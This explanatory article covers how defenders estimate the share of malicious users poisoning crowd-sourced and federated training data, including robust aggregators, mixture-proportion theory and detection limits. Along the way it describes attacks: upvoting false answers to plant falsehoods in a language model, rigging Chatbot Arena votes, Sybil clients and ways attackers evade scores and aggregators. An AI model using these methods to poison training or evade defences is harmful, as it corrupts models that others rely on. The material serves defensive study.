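# Estimating the share of malicious users in crowd-sourced and federated training data

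## What is being estimated, and why defenders need it

Many machine-learning systems learn from people whom nobody has vetted. Users mark emails as spam, rate a chatbot's answers, or let their phones help train a keyboard's word predictions. Some may do so in bad faith. *Poisoning* means sending false data, labels, votes or model updates in order to change what a model learns. The *malicious share*, written α, is the fraction of contributing users or devices that are malicious. Defenders rarely know α, but several of the standard defences against poisoning require them to set the number of attackers.

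### The two settings

Gmail's spam filter learns in part from crowd-sourced data in the form of users' reports, so spammers file reports too. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), writing from inside Google, described how advanced spammer groups regularly report large volumes of spam as "not spam" and counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

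Ratings of chatbot answers raise the same problem. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal to train an update of GPT-4o, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's account mentions no attack, but strangers' ratings could affect the model's behaviour. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated such an attack in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025). Their attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true or a false answer, then upvotes the false one. A few hundred such interactions, mixed into ordinary feedback, were enough to plant falsehoods in a small open model.

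In *federated learning*, each participating device or organisation, known as a *client*, trains on its own data and sends a central server only a model update, which is a long list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) separates cross-silo training, among a fairly small number of organisations, from cross-device training, where the clients are individual devices. Google's Gboard keyboard uses cross-device training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports that the older of two Gboard training systems used 8.5 million different devices in 3,000 rounds over 38 days.

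A round has three steps, as Yi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning*, set them out. The server picks a random group of clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains that model on its local data and uploads an update. The server then combines the updates into a new model. In the standard method, federated averaging, the combination is a weighted mean:

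$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{q_k}{q}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the model before the round, $\Delta_k$ is client k's update, $q_k$ is the number of training records client k claims to hold, and $q$ is the total of those claims.

A poisoning client follows the same steps but uploads a bad update. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. They then added clients whose images of 1s were labeled 7. With one such client, the final model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, it misclassified 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

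Both bad clients could belong to one person. Accounts that a single attacker runs under many names are called *Sybil accounts*. α is a share of accounts, since those are what a server can see, so a thousand fake profiles on one laptop count as a thousand malicious users.

Defenders usually start from an *anomaly score*, a number that measures how unusual a contribution looks. In federated learning, it may be the distance between one client's update and everybody else's. For a spam filter, it could be how often a user's reports contradict other people's on the same mail. Scoring individual clients requires the server to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation, a cryptographic scheme that reveals only their sum.

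### Users, records and influence

A claim that "2% of the system is malicious" is ambiguous. It may refer to users, to the records they supply, or to their pull on the finished model, and these can be far apart. Suppose that 2% of accounts are malicious and that each of them sends ten times the normal volume. Out of every 100 accounts, the 98 honest ones send 98 units of data and the 2 malicious ones send 20, so the attackers supply 20 units out of 118, or about 17% of the records. If malicious users send r times the normal volume, their share of the records is

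$$\frac{\alpha r}{\alpha r + 1 - \alpha}$$

Using the formula to estimate α from the share of false records requires knowing r. If a defender audits a random sample of records and finds 17% of them false, the attackers could be 2% of accounts contributing ten times the normal volume, or 17% of accounts contributing the normal volume. Bursztein advises limiting how many examples each user can contribute. A cap at the normal volume would not change α, but in the first case it would cut the attackers' share of the records from 17% to 2%.

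Influence is harder to determine, because in federated averaging a client's weight depends on the number of records it claims, and the server never sees those records. Yi and colleagues study attackers who submit an inflated count along with a bad update. Fung and colleagues point out that even checking the counts would help little, because an attacker can clone a dataset to make it bigger.

A client's weight also doesn't limit its influence. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) consider *Byzantine* clients, which may send anything, through malice or malfunction, and may know what every other client sent. They prove that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, such as a plain average, a single Byzantine client can force the result to be any vector, even among a million clients. The attacker subtracts the other clients' weighted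 contributions from the desired result, then divides by the weight of his own client.

The digit experiment is a milder example. Only two of the 12 clients were Sybils, but only one honest client held any 1s, so the Sybils outnumbered honest clients two to one on the digit under attack.

Malicious users' share of a training round can also differ from their share of all users because some devices participate more often than others. Gboard's older system was more likely to select devices that were often available, or available at unpopular times. An attacker whose phones were always charging and connected to Wi-Fi would probably make up more of each round than of the user base. α is the share of users, so an estimate of any other share needs to be converted before it is compared with α.

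### Detection, estimation and identification

A defender may want to know whether there are any attackers, how many there are, or which users they are. A hypothetical example shows how these tasks differ. Suppose 10,000 users each get an anomaly score, and a threshold flags 5% of honest users and 30% of malicious ones. With no attackers, about 500 users would be flagged, with a standard deviation of 22. The defender counts 750, which is more than eleven standard deviations higher, so there are almost certainly attackers in the crowd. This completes the first task, *detection*.

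*Estimation* finds α, the share of attackers, by setting the expected fraction of flags, 0.05(1 − α) + 0.30α, equal to the observed 0.075. This gives α = 10%, or about 1,000 attackers, with a standard error of roughly one percentage point.

*Identification* works poorly. About 450 of the 750 flagged users are honest, and about 700 attackers fall below the threshold. Banning every flagged account would remove more honest users than attackers and still leave most of the attackers in place.

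The estimate works because it combines weak evidence from all users. With a hundred times as many users, the standard error would shrink to a tenth of a percentage point, but the defender would still have only one score per user and would know no more about any particular one. Unlike detection, which needs only the flag rate for honest users, the estimate depends on both flag rates, 5% and 30%, and a defender who has them wrong will get α wrong too.

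Detecting no malicious users is also weak evidence that there are none. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes. The site already ran malicious-user detection, and its developers said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. But in simulation, 696 dishonest votes lifted a model that already had about 20,000 votes from second place to first. The attacker needed about 45,000 interactions to come across the right model often enough, which is a lot for one account but only a small number each if spread across a few thousand accounts.

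### Where the number enters a defence

A defence can work without identifying which clients are malicious. A *robust aggregator* is a rule for combining updates that limits the effect of up to a set number of malicious clients. Many such rules need that number as an input.

The trimmed mean is the easiest to follow. For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' values, discards a fraction β from the top and the same fraction from the bottom, and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves error bounds for this rule when β is at least α, the malicious share of clients, and below one half. The server therefore needs an estimate of α to choose β well. Suppose there are seven clients and one parameter. Five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious ones send 8. The plain mean is 3.0. If the server trims one value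 from each end, an 8 remains and the result is 2.44. If it trims two from each end, the result is 1.1, close to the honest mean of 1.0.

Yin and colleagues also tested the rule on handwritten digits spread over 40 machines, two of which trained on false labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on). With plain averaging, the false labels reduced test accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. With the trimmed mean, and β set to the true share of malicious machines, 5%, accuracy was 86.9%.

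Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one client's update and uses it unchanged. With n clients, of which f may be malicious, it scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest score. Leaving distant updates out of the sum prevents an attack by two colluding clients. If the sum covered all updates, one attacker could send an enormous update that drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other could send exactly that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance. In the seven-client example with f = 2, every score covers three neighbours. The three middle honest updates score 0.06 each, while each update of 8 scores about 94 because it has only one close neighbour. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a slight variant that discards the f furthest updates, and it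 also requires f to be set in advance.

Filters that remove suspicious clients also need an estimate of how many clients are malicious. Multi-Krum, as Fung and colleagues describe it, removes the f most distant updates. FedRA, by Yi and colleagues, gives each client an anomaly score, estimates the number of malicious clients from the distribution of scores, and removes that many clients with the highest scores.

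FedRA makes a fresh estimate in every round because the true count changes from round to round, even when α does not. Suppose 5% of 10,000 clients are malicious and the server samples 100 clients per round. The average round contains five malicious clients, but well over a third of rounds contain more. A fixed setting would have to allow for 11 malicious clients, more than twice the average, to cover 99% of rounds. Researchers write f for the true number and f̂ for the assumed number, which the aggregator is set to withstand. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) proves that setting f̂ too low can ruin the result and that setting it too high reduces accuracy.

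Some defences have no such setting. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter, reached 87.2% in the 40-machine test without using α. Its error bound contains an extra term, which matters when each client holds few records. FoolsGold, built by Fung and colleagues, gives less weight to clients whose updates keep pointing in similar directions. It assumes that Sybils share a goal and honest clients have varied data, rather than assuming how many attackers there are.

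### The honest majority

Krum, the trimmed mean and the median all assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Krum's exact condition is 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of malicious clients and n is the total, so it allows at most 48 malicious clients out of 100. Chen and colleagues restrict their analysis to f < n/2 and cite earlier work proving that the problem is intractable beyond that point.

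The limit exists because updates alone cannot show which of two equally large groups is honest. If half of the clients send updates near 1 and the other half send updates near 8, either group could be the honest one. In the seven-client example, if an operator ignored the limit and set f to 4, each Krum score would cover only one neighbour. Because the two attackers both sent 8, their scores would be exactly zero, and Krum would select their update.

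Whether the assumption is reasonable depends mostly on how hard it is to get an account. Fung and colleagues call assumptions about the proportion of honest clients unrealistic because an attacker can create many Sybils, and Bursztein describes busy black-market forums that sell accounts and IP addresses. But to control a majority of the 8.5 million devices in the Gboard run, an attacker would need more than four million phones or convincing imitations of them. A small ratings site with free registration has much less protection.

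Even when most users are honest, the subset that affects a particular result may not have an honest majority. If α is 20% and the server samples ten clients a round, attackers make up at least half of the sample in about one round in thirty. In the digit experiment, ten of the twelve clients were honest, but that did not help with the 1s.

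## When scores reveal the malicious share: mathematical results

A defender sees the anomaly scores of all users in one heap. Write $F_0$ for the distribution of scores among honest users and $F_1$ for the distribution among malicious ones. The distribution of the whole heap is then

$$F = (1-\alpha)F_0 + \alpha F_1$$

For any set of scores A, such as all scores above 3, F(A) is the fraction of all users who score in A, $F_0(A)$ is the fraction of honest users who do, and $F_1(A)$ is the fraction of malicious users who do. If the defender flags everyone in A, $F_0(A)$ is the false-positive rate and $F_1(A)$ is the detection rate.

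Statisticians call the task of recovering α from such a mixture *mixture proportion estimation*. Much of the theory was developed for problems that don't involve attackers. Meinshausen and Rice (2006), in *Estimating the proportion of false null hypotheses*, wanted to help astronomers count small objects beyond Neptune by detecting when they briefly dim a star. The survey would run about 100 billion tests a year, of which between tens and a few thousand would be real events. The astronomers mainly wanted to know how many events were real, rather than which ones.

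The 10% estimate in the earlier example of 750 flagged users relied on knowing both flag rates. A defender may be able to learn $F_0$ from users he has reason to trust, but attackers control $F_1$ and can change it at any time. The mathematical question is therefore how far $F$ and $F_0$ determine α when $F_1$ is unknown.

### Different shares, same scores

Without some restriction on $F_1$, they don't pin it down at all. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (a different Blanchard from the one behind Krum), give a short proof. Take any number γ between 0 and 1 − α, and relabel a share γ of the users from honest to malicious:

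$$F = (1-\alpha-\gamma)F_0 + (\alpha+\gamma)F_1', \qquad F_1' = \frac{\alpha F_1+\gamma F_0}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

Multiplying out gives back the original F. Both descriptions fit the scores perfectly, so even scores from infinitely many users would not be enough to tell which is correct. Statisticians call such an α not *identifiable*.

Suppose 5% of users are malicious and their scores always follow some abnormal distribution G. Now suppose instead that 10% are malicious, but each of them behaves honestly half the time. In both crowds, 95% of the scores come from $F_0$ and 5% come from G. Attackers who behave honestly part of the time look like fewer attackers, and attackers who always score like honest users don't show up at all. (Several scores per user could separate the two crowds, because the part-time attackers would have a mixed record. A single score each cannot.)

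The smallest malicious share consistent with the scores is still well defined. It is the smallest a for which F can be written as $(1-a)F_0 + aQ$, where Q can be any distribution. Blanchard, Lee and Scott call this share π*, written α* here. The true α is at least α*, and any excess consists of malicious users whose scores could have come from additional honest users.

### A lower bound from one threshold

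The defender can get a lower bound on α with one line of algebra. Whatever the attackers do, their detection rate is at most 100%, so replacing $F_1(A)$ with 1 in the mixture can only make the right-hand side larger:

$$F(A) \le (1-\alpha)F_0(A) + \alpha$$

Solving for α gives

$$\alpha \ge \frac{F(A)-F_0(A)}{1-F_0(A)}$$

The bound holds for every set A and every kind of attacker. It needs only the fraction of users flagged and the false-positive rate.

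If a test with a false-positive rate of 1% flags 400 of 10,000 users, the lower bound on the malicious share is (0.04 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or 3.0%. This means at least about 300 users are malicious, assuming the false-positive rate is right.

If the defender also knows the detection rate, the bound becomes an estimate:

$$\alpha = \frac{F(A)-F_0(A)}{F_1(A)-F_0(A)}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate the fraction of people who are ill from the fraction who test positive on an imperfect test. With a detection rate of 60%, the 400 flags imply that α is 0.03/0.59, or 5.1%. But attackers, unlike patients, may study the detector to evade it, and the estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. It would be 3.4% at a rate of 90% and 7.7% at 40%. The lower bound is 3.0% whatever the detection rate.

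With 10,000 users, sampling error is small. The flagged fraction of 4% has a standard error of 0.20 percentage points. The standard error is nearly the same for the lower bound, but rises to 0.33 points for the corrected estimate because the correction divides by 0.59. A 95% interval for the corrected estimate is about 4.4% to 5.7%.

The false-positive rate is a much bigger worry. Suppose it is really 3%, perhaps because the defender measured it on unusually careful users. The same 400 flags now give a bound of (0.04 − 0.03)/0.97, or 1.0%, and the corrected estimate falls from 5.1% to 1.8%. An error of two percentage points has moved the bound by ten standard errors. More users would shrink the standard error but would not correct this mistake. If the false-positive rate were really 4%, honest users would account for every flag.

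### When the bound reaches the true share

The defender is free to choose A, and some choices give a higher bound than others. To find the best, suppose that the three distributions have densities $f$, $f_0$ and $f_1$. Dividing the mixture by $f_0$ gives

$$\frac{f}{f_0} = 1-\alpha+\alpha\frac{f_1}{f_0}$$

The best A flags everybody except those with the scores at which this ratio is lowest. The bound then comes to one minus the lowest value of the ratio, which is

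$$\alpha^* = \alpha\left(1-\inf\frac{f_1}{f_0}\right)$$

where inf means the lowest value that the ratio takes or approaches. The largest bound equals α only if $f_1/f_0$ falls to zero somewhere. Somewhere on the scale there must be scores that honest users get and attackers, by comparison, almost never do. Blanchard, Lee and Scott call $F_1$ a "proper novelty distribution" when it meets this condition. Later papers, including *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), say that $F_1$ is *irreducible* with respect to $F_0$.

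The condition concerns the attackers' most innocent-looking scores. Extreme scores make some attackers easy to spot but don't help count the others. In the example where 10% of users are attackers who behave honestly half the time, α* would still be 5% even if G lay entirely beyond the range of honest users' scores.

If honest and malicious scores are both normal with the same spread, and the malicious ones are shifted upward, the ratio $f_1/f_0$ falls toward zero at the low end and the condition holds. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the general rule that two normal distributions with different means meet the condition if the honest variance is at least as large as the malicious one. The condition can fail when malicious scores vary more than honest ones. For example, if honest scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and malicious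 scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the ratio never drops below 0.26, its value at a score of −2/3, so α* is only 74% of α. If 10% of users were malicious, even unlimited data would support a claim of at most 7.4%.

A defender can't tell from the scores whether the irreducibility condition holds. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) treats it as an assumption about hidden components that has no direct empirical test, because the observable distributions determine at most the largest share of F that $F_0$ could account for. A defender who reports α* as the malicious share is therefore relying on some outside reason to think that attackers can't pass for ordinary users, for example that a poisoned update has to point in an unusual direction to do damage.

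Even when the condition holds, estimates of the malicious share may converge slowly. Blanchard, Lee and Scott construct an estimator that converges to the true share as the number of users grows, but they prove that no estimator has a universal rate of convergence. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes their estimator's convergence as possibly "arbitrarily slow". Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, obtained a rate under a stronger condition. It requires an *anchor set*, a range of scores that a definite fraction of honest users get and no attacker ever gets. The error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\min(m,n)}$, where n is the number of users and m is the number of scores known to be honest, so increasing both a hundredfold cuts the error to a tenth. The shifted bell curves fail this stronger condition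 because a malicious score can fall anywhere on the scale, however rarely.

There is no matching upper bound. Blanchard, Lee and Scott prove that a confidence limit of the form "at most 8% of users are malicious" cannot be valid for all attackers unless it is trivial. Suppose that 99% of users are malicious and copy the honest score distribution, except that they avoid a narrow range of scores that only one honest user in a billion gets. The condition for identifiability holds because attackers never get those scores. But 10,000 scores from this crowd would look just like 10,000 from a clean one, so any valid upper limit would have to allow for 99%. A defender can therefore become confident from scores alone that attackers are present, but not that they are absent. The theorem has an exception for scores that take only finitely many values, such as a count of strikes from 0 to 3. A large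 enough sample of honest users would include every possible value, so an upper limit is possible if attackers avoid at least one of them.

### Estimates from p-values

So far, the defender has had to choose the threshold, and different thresholds give different estimates of the malicious share. Statisticians who run thousands of tests at once face the same choice, and their methods apply here once each score is converted to a p-value, the fraction of honest users who would score at least as high. This definition spreads honest users' p-values evenly between 0 and 1, so 10% are below 0.1 and 50% are below 0.5. If the score separates malicious users from honest ones well, most malicious users' p-values are near zero.

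Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, starts from the other end. Hardly any malicious users should have large p-values, so nearly everyone with a p-value above some cut-off t is honest. Honest users put a fraction 1 − t of their number there, so counting the users above t and scaling up gives the honest share. The malicious share is what remains:

$$\hat\alpha = 1-\frac{\#\{p_i>t\}}{(1-t)\,n}$$

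Storey needed the honest share to estimate how many of a researcher's "discoveries" are false. His formula is the same lower bound, with A as the set of p-values up to t. His simulations use t = 0.5, which "flags" half of all honest users, whereas a detection system would flag the top 1% of the honest scale.

A p-value threshold of 0.5 is far too loose for banning accounts but works rather well for estimating how many users are malicious. In the earlier example of 10,000 users and 400 flags, the detection rate was 60% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If malicious scores are bell-shaped like honest ones but shifted upward, those rates imply a shift of 2.58 standard deviations, and about 4,750 users should have p-values above 0.5. Storey's formula, which does not require the detection rate, then gives a malicious share of 1 − 4,750/5,000, or 5.0%, against a true share of 5.1%.

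The standard error, however, is now one percentage point, five times that of the bound at the 1% threshold. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the middle of the honest score distribution. If 49% of honest users, instead of 50%, have p-values above 0.5, a crowd with no attackers will appear to be 2% malicious.

On average the formula underestimates the malicious share, because it counts any malicious user above the cut-off as honest. Storey ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 tests each, with real effects shifted by two standard deviations. When the true honest share was 40%, the average estimate was 42.6%, which put the malicious share at 57.4% instead of 60%. A higher cut-off reduces this bias but leaves fewer p-values to count, and Storey gives an automatic method for choosing the cut-off.

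An estimate that is low on average can still be too high in any particular sample. Meinshausen and Rice wanted a figure that, with 95% confidence, is not above the true share. They search over all thresholds at once and subtract an allowance for luck at each:

$$\hat\alpha = \sup_{0<t<1}\frac{F_n(t)-t-b_n\,\delta(t)}{1-t}$$

Here $F_n(t)$ is the observed fraction of p-values at or below t, and sup means the largest value over all t. Without the last term in the numerator, $b_n\delta(t)$, the formula would give the lower bound at its most favourable threshold, and a defender who searched enough thresholds would always find one where chance had produced an excess. This allowance is large enough that, if every user is honest, the excess stays below it at all thresholds simultaneously in at least 95% of samples.

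The allowance δ(t) should depend on the threshold t, because the fraction of honest users below t varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t(1-t)/n}$, which is tiny when t is near zero. A constant allowance therefore discards evidence at small t, where rare attackers are easiest to see. Meinshausen and Rice recommend setting δ(t) to $\sqrt{t(1-t)}$. In simulations with 1,000 tests, of which ten were real effects, the constant allowance missed all ten even when the effects were very large. The recommended allowance detected a substantial part of them once the shift exceeded about three standard deviations.

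For the 10,000 users, the recommended allowance at the 1% threshold is about a third of a percentage point, which lowers the bound from 3.0% to 2.7%. When the attackers' scores are bell-shaped, the search would usually find a higher bound, about 3.4%, at a looser threshold between 5% and 8%. This is well below the true share of 5.1%, but it has a guarantee, unlike Storey's estimate of 5.0%.

### Rare and weak attackers

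All of this gets harder as attackers become fewer and their scores less unusual. For bell-shaped scores, mathematicians have worked out exactly how unusual the scores must be. Let honest scores be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let malicious scores be the same but shifted upward. With n users, write the malicious share and the shift as

$$\alpha = n^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r\ln n}$$

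The exponent β (unrelated to the trimming fraction) measures how rare attackers are, with √n attackers at β = ½ and one at β = 1. The number r measures how strong they are. At r = 1, a typical attacker scores about as high as the most extreme honest user. When there are more than √n attackers, or 1,000 in a million users, their effect on the bulk of the scores is larger than the random variation, so even a modest fixed shift becomes detectable as the number of users grows. When β is between ½ and 1, whether the attackers can be detected depends on r.

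Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, credit the boundary to the mathematician Yuri Ingster. In the limit of many users, a test can tell an infiltrated crowd from a clean one if r is above ρ*(β), and no test can if r is below it:

$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34\\[4pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1\end{cases}$$

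When β is above ¾, the attackers are so few that the defender can look only at the highest score. With ten attackers among a million users, the shift has to be at least about 3.1 for this to work. When β is below ¾, better evidence comes from a slight surplus of fairly high scores, none of them remarkable individually.

The test that Donoho and Jin analyse, *higher criticism*, looks for such a surplus. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist proud of finding 11 significant results among 250 tests at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the *number* of significant results was itself significant. Donoho and Jin do this at every level t up to some limit and take the largest value:

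$$HC=\max_t\ \frac{\sqrt n\,\bigl(F_n(t)-t\bigr)}{\sqrt{t(1-t)}}$$

They prove that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without knowing β or r, whereas the classical optimal test needs both. Higher criticism is also closely related to the estimator of the previous section. Meinshausen and Rice show that, with matching critical values, it raises an alarm exactly when their lower bound on α is above zero.

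When r is below ¼, the most informative threshold is twice the attackers' typical score. Few attackers score that high, but as the threshold rises, the number of honest users above it falls even faster than the number of attackers, so the surplus of high scores is easier to detect.

Estimating the share of malicious users requires a stronger signal than detecting that it isn't zero. The defender can no longer rely on the few attackers in the far tail and needs a threshold that a good part of them pass, somewhere near μ. About $n^{1-r}$ honest users score above μ, ignoring slowly varying factors, and this number varies by chance by about its square root. The number of attackers, $n^{1-\beta}$, exceeds this variation if r > 2β − 1, which is the condition that Meinshausen and Rice prove for their estimator. To identify the attackers, the defender needs them to outnumber the honest users above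 the threshold, which requires r > β. Meinshausen and Rice give the same condition for a version of their estimator modelled on false-discovery methods. If the defender won't accept even one false accusation, r must exceed 1.

With a million users and β = 0.6, there are about 251 attackers, or 0.025% of the crowd. The conditions translate into these shifts:

| Task | Condition | Shift, in standard deviations |
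|---|---|---|
| Detect that there are attackers | r > β − ½ = 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Estimate their share | r > 2β − 1 = 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Identify most of them, with fewer honest users than attackers on the list | r > β = 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Identify most of them, with no honest users on the list | r > 1 | 5.3 |

The main practical result is the difference between the first and third rows. At a shift of 4.1, a threshold of 4.1 flags about 125 attackers along with 24 honest users. At a shift of 1.7, any list that included a large share of the attackers would consist almost entirely of honest users.

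But these limits apply as the crowd grows indefinitely, and a million users are too few for the limit in the first row to hold. At a shift of 1.7, the recommended threshold is about 3.3, and about 440 honest users, give or take 21, score above it along with 12 attackers. That surplus is a little over half a standard deviation, while higher criticism needs a surplus above 2.3 to raise an alarm in a crowd this size, so the 251 attackers would almost certainly go unnoticed. By the same arithmetic, detecting them requires a shift of about 2.5 or more. At 2.5, a threshold of 4 catches about 17 attackers on top of 32 honest users, a surplus of three standard deviations. Donoho and Jin note that the number of users needed "can become enormous" near the boundary. Their own simulation uses 1,000 attackers in a million and a shift of 2.04, which is comfortably above the boundary.

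The boundary also depends on the bell shape. If honest users have extreme scores more often (heavier tails), looking at more extreme scores no longer helps the defender. For the double exponential distribution, Donoho and Jin find that detection requires r > 2β − 1, with the shift measured on a scale suited to that distribution. Meinshausen and Rice point out that this is the same as their condition for estimating the malicious share. In a large enough crowd, a defender who can detect that such attackers exist can therefore also estimate how many there are.

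### When the scores are not independent

The p-value methods and the detection boundary assume that users' scores are independent, but honest users' scores are often correlated. For example, a news story can lead thousands of people to rate the same chatbot answers in the same unusual way, or a bug in one phone model can distort the updates of everyone who owns it. Either can cause many honest users to be flagged together.

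Even a weak correlation between users' flags matters when there are many users. If the flags of any two users have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the flagged fraction is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In the example with 10,000 users and 400 flags, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by 101 and raises the standard error from 0.2 percentage points to 2. Adding users would not fix this, since the standard error would still be 2 points with a million users. A defender who assumes independence would report 3.0% as a solid result when ordinary correlation between flags could have produced much of it. Meinshausen and Rice mention a related method for dependent tests, but it relies on permuting the data, which their problem did not allow.

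Meinshausen and Rice's lower bound remains valid when attackers coordinate, because its proof assumes independence only among the honest p-values and allows for the worst case among the others. However, a thousand Sybil accounts that all send the same update can make a corrected estimate very unreliable, since a test that would catch 60% of independent attackers may catch all of the copies or none of them.

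### When the honest distribution is wrong

All the methods need $F_0$, which defenders rarely know exactly. They usually estimate it from the scores of users believed to be honest, such as employees or accounts with a long record. Suppose the 1% false-positive rate came from 1,000 such users, ten of whom were flagged. Its standard error is 0.3 percentage points, larger than the 0.2 points due to the 10,000 users under examination. Together, these errors give the lower bound a standard error of nearly 0.4 points.

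Blanchard, Lee and Scott build both errors into a guarantee that covers every threshold the defender might pick:

$$\alpha \ge 1-\frac{1-\hat F(A)+\varepsilon_n}{1-\hat F_0(A)-\varepsilon_m}$$

The hats mark observed fractions, and $\varepsilon_n$ and $\varepsilon_m$ are margins of error for the two samples. These margins weaken the bound substantially when the samples are small. If the margins are constant across thresholds, 95% confidence with 10,000 scores in each sample requires margins of about 1.5 percentage points each, and the 3.0% bound at the 1% threshold falls to almost zero. With 100,000 scores in each sample, the bound is 2.1%.

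Margins of this kind account for random sampling error, but not for a trusted sample that is unrepresentative of honest users. If some of the trusted users are secretly malicious, the defender overestimates the false-positive rate and underestimates α. With 2% attackers in the trusted sample and the same 60% detection rate, the apparent false-positive rate would be 2.2% instead of 1%, and the lower bound would fall from 3.0% to 1.9% but remain valid. Trusted users who are *more* regular than ordinary honest people cause the opposite error, as in the case where the true false-positive rate was 3%. The defender then counts eccentric but honest users as attackers, and the supposed lower bound can exceed the true share.

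When attackers are rare, $F_0$ must be known much more accurately, because the evidence lies in the extreme tail. In the million-user example with a shift of 2.5, the test compares 49 high scorers with an expected 32. If honest users exceeded the threshold at a rate of 49 per million, there would be no surplus. A trusted sample of 100,000 people would contain only about three such scores at the expected rate and five at the higher one, too few to tell the rates apart. A defender could fit a bell curve to the middle of the honest scores and extrapolate the tail, but then an alarm might only mean that honest scores don't follow the curve that far out.

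In federated learning, many anomaly scores measure a client's distance from the other clients, so attackers change the honest clients' scores as well as their own. In the earlier example of seven clients, the five honest ones are at most 0.2 from their own average. Including the two attackers moves the average to 3.0, at least 1.8 away from every honest client. A defender who calibrated on clean rounds and flagged any distance above 0.3 would flag all seven clients, and the formula would give a malicious share of 100%. Measuring distance from the median reduces the problem. The median here is 1.1, so the honest clients are at most 0.3 from it and the attackers are 6.9 away.

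A defender with no trusted sample has to infer both distributions from the same set of scores, for instance by clustering clients' scores into two groups and treating the larger one as honest. Because the defender doesn't know $F_0$, they have to make assumptions about its shape and assume that most clients are honest. Under secure aggregation, the defender can only test users in pools.

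## What a wrong estimate costs: mathematical results

A robust aggregator's setting f̂ must be at least f, the true number of malicious clients. The defender therefore needs an upper bound on f, but anomaly scores generally give only a lower bound. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when f̂ is below or above f.

They judge an aggregator by comparing its error with the ordinary disagreement among honest clients. Take n updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and let S be any group of n − f of them, with average $\bar x_S$. An aggregator A is *(f, κ)-robust* if

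$$\|A(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

for all possible updates and every such group. The left side is the squared distance between the aggregator's output and the group's average. The right side is the group's variance multiplied by κ, so a small κ means a small error. The inequality has to hold for every group of n − f clients because the server doesn't know which group is the honest one. If all honest clients send the same update, their variance is zero and the aggregator must return exactly that update.

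### Setting the number too low

The trimmed mean fails this last requirement as soon as f̂ is below f. Suppose that the n − f honest clients all send 0 and the f malicious ones all send M. Discarding the f̂ highest and f̂ lowest values leaves f − f̂ attackers in the average, which comes to

$$M\,\frac{f-\hat f}{n-2\hat f}$$

Chen and colleagues set M to 1, which is enough for their proof. The honest variance is zero but the error is not, so no κ satisfies the inequality. Attackers choose M, so they can make the error as large as they like. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious and f̂ is set to 9. Trimming nine values from each end leaves 82, one of them from an attacker. If the honest clients all send 0 and the attackers each send a million, the output is about 12,000 instead of 0.

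In training, the same mistake can make the model's loss grow without limit from any starting point. But these theorems show only that *some* aggregators fail when f exceeds f̂. The coordinate-wise median, for instance, does not use f̂.

### Setting the number too high

An aggregator that can withstand f̂ attackers also withstands any smaller number, but its κ can't be lower than

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

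The proof uses a single example in which 80 of 100 clients send 0, 20 send 1, and f̂ = 20. The aggregator can't rule out that the 80 are the honest clients and agree perfectly, so it must return 0. Suppose that only ten clients are malicious and that all ten send 0. The honest average is then 20/90, or 0.22. The squared error is 0.049 and the honest variance is 0.173, a ratio of 0.29, which matches the formula.

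With n = 100 and f = 10, the lowest possible κ is 0.125 when f̂ = 10, 0.29 when f̂ = 20 and 0.80 when f̂ = 40. Because κ refers to squared distances, the distance itself grows by a factor of about 2.5 between f̂ = 10 and f̂ = 40. Chen and colleagues also construct an aggregator whose κ is at most 84 times the lower bound. It replaces each update with the average of its n − f̂ nearest neighbours and then applies Krum. Because the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of up to 84, they show how the error grows with f̂ but give only a rough idea of its size.

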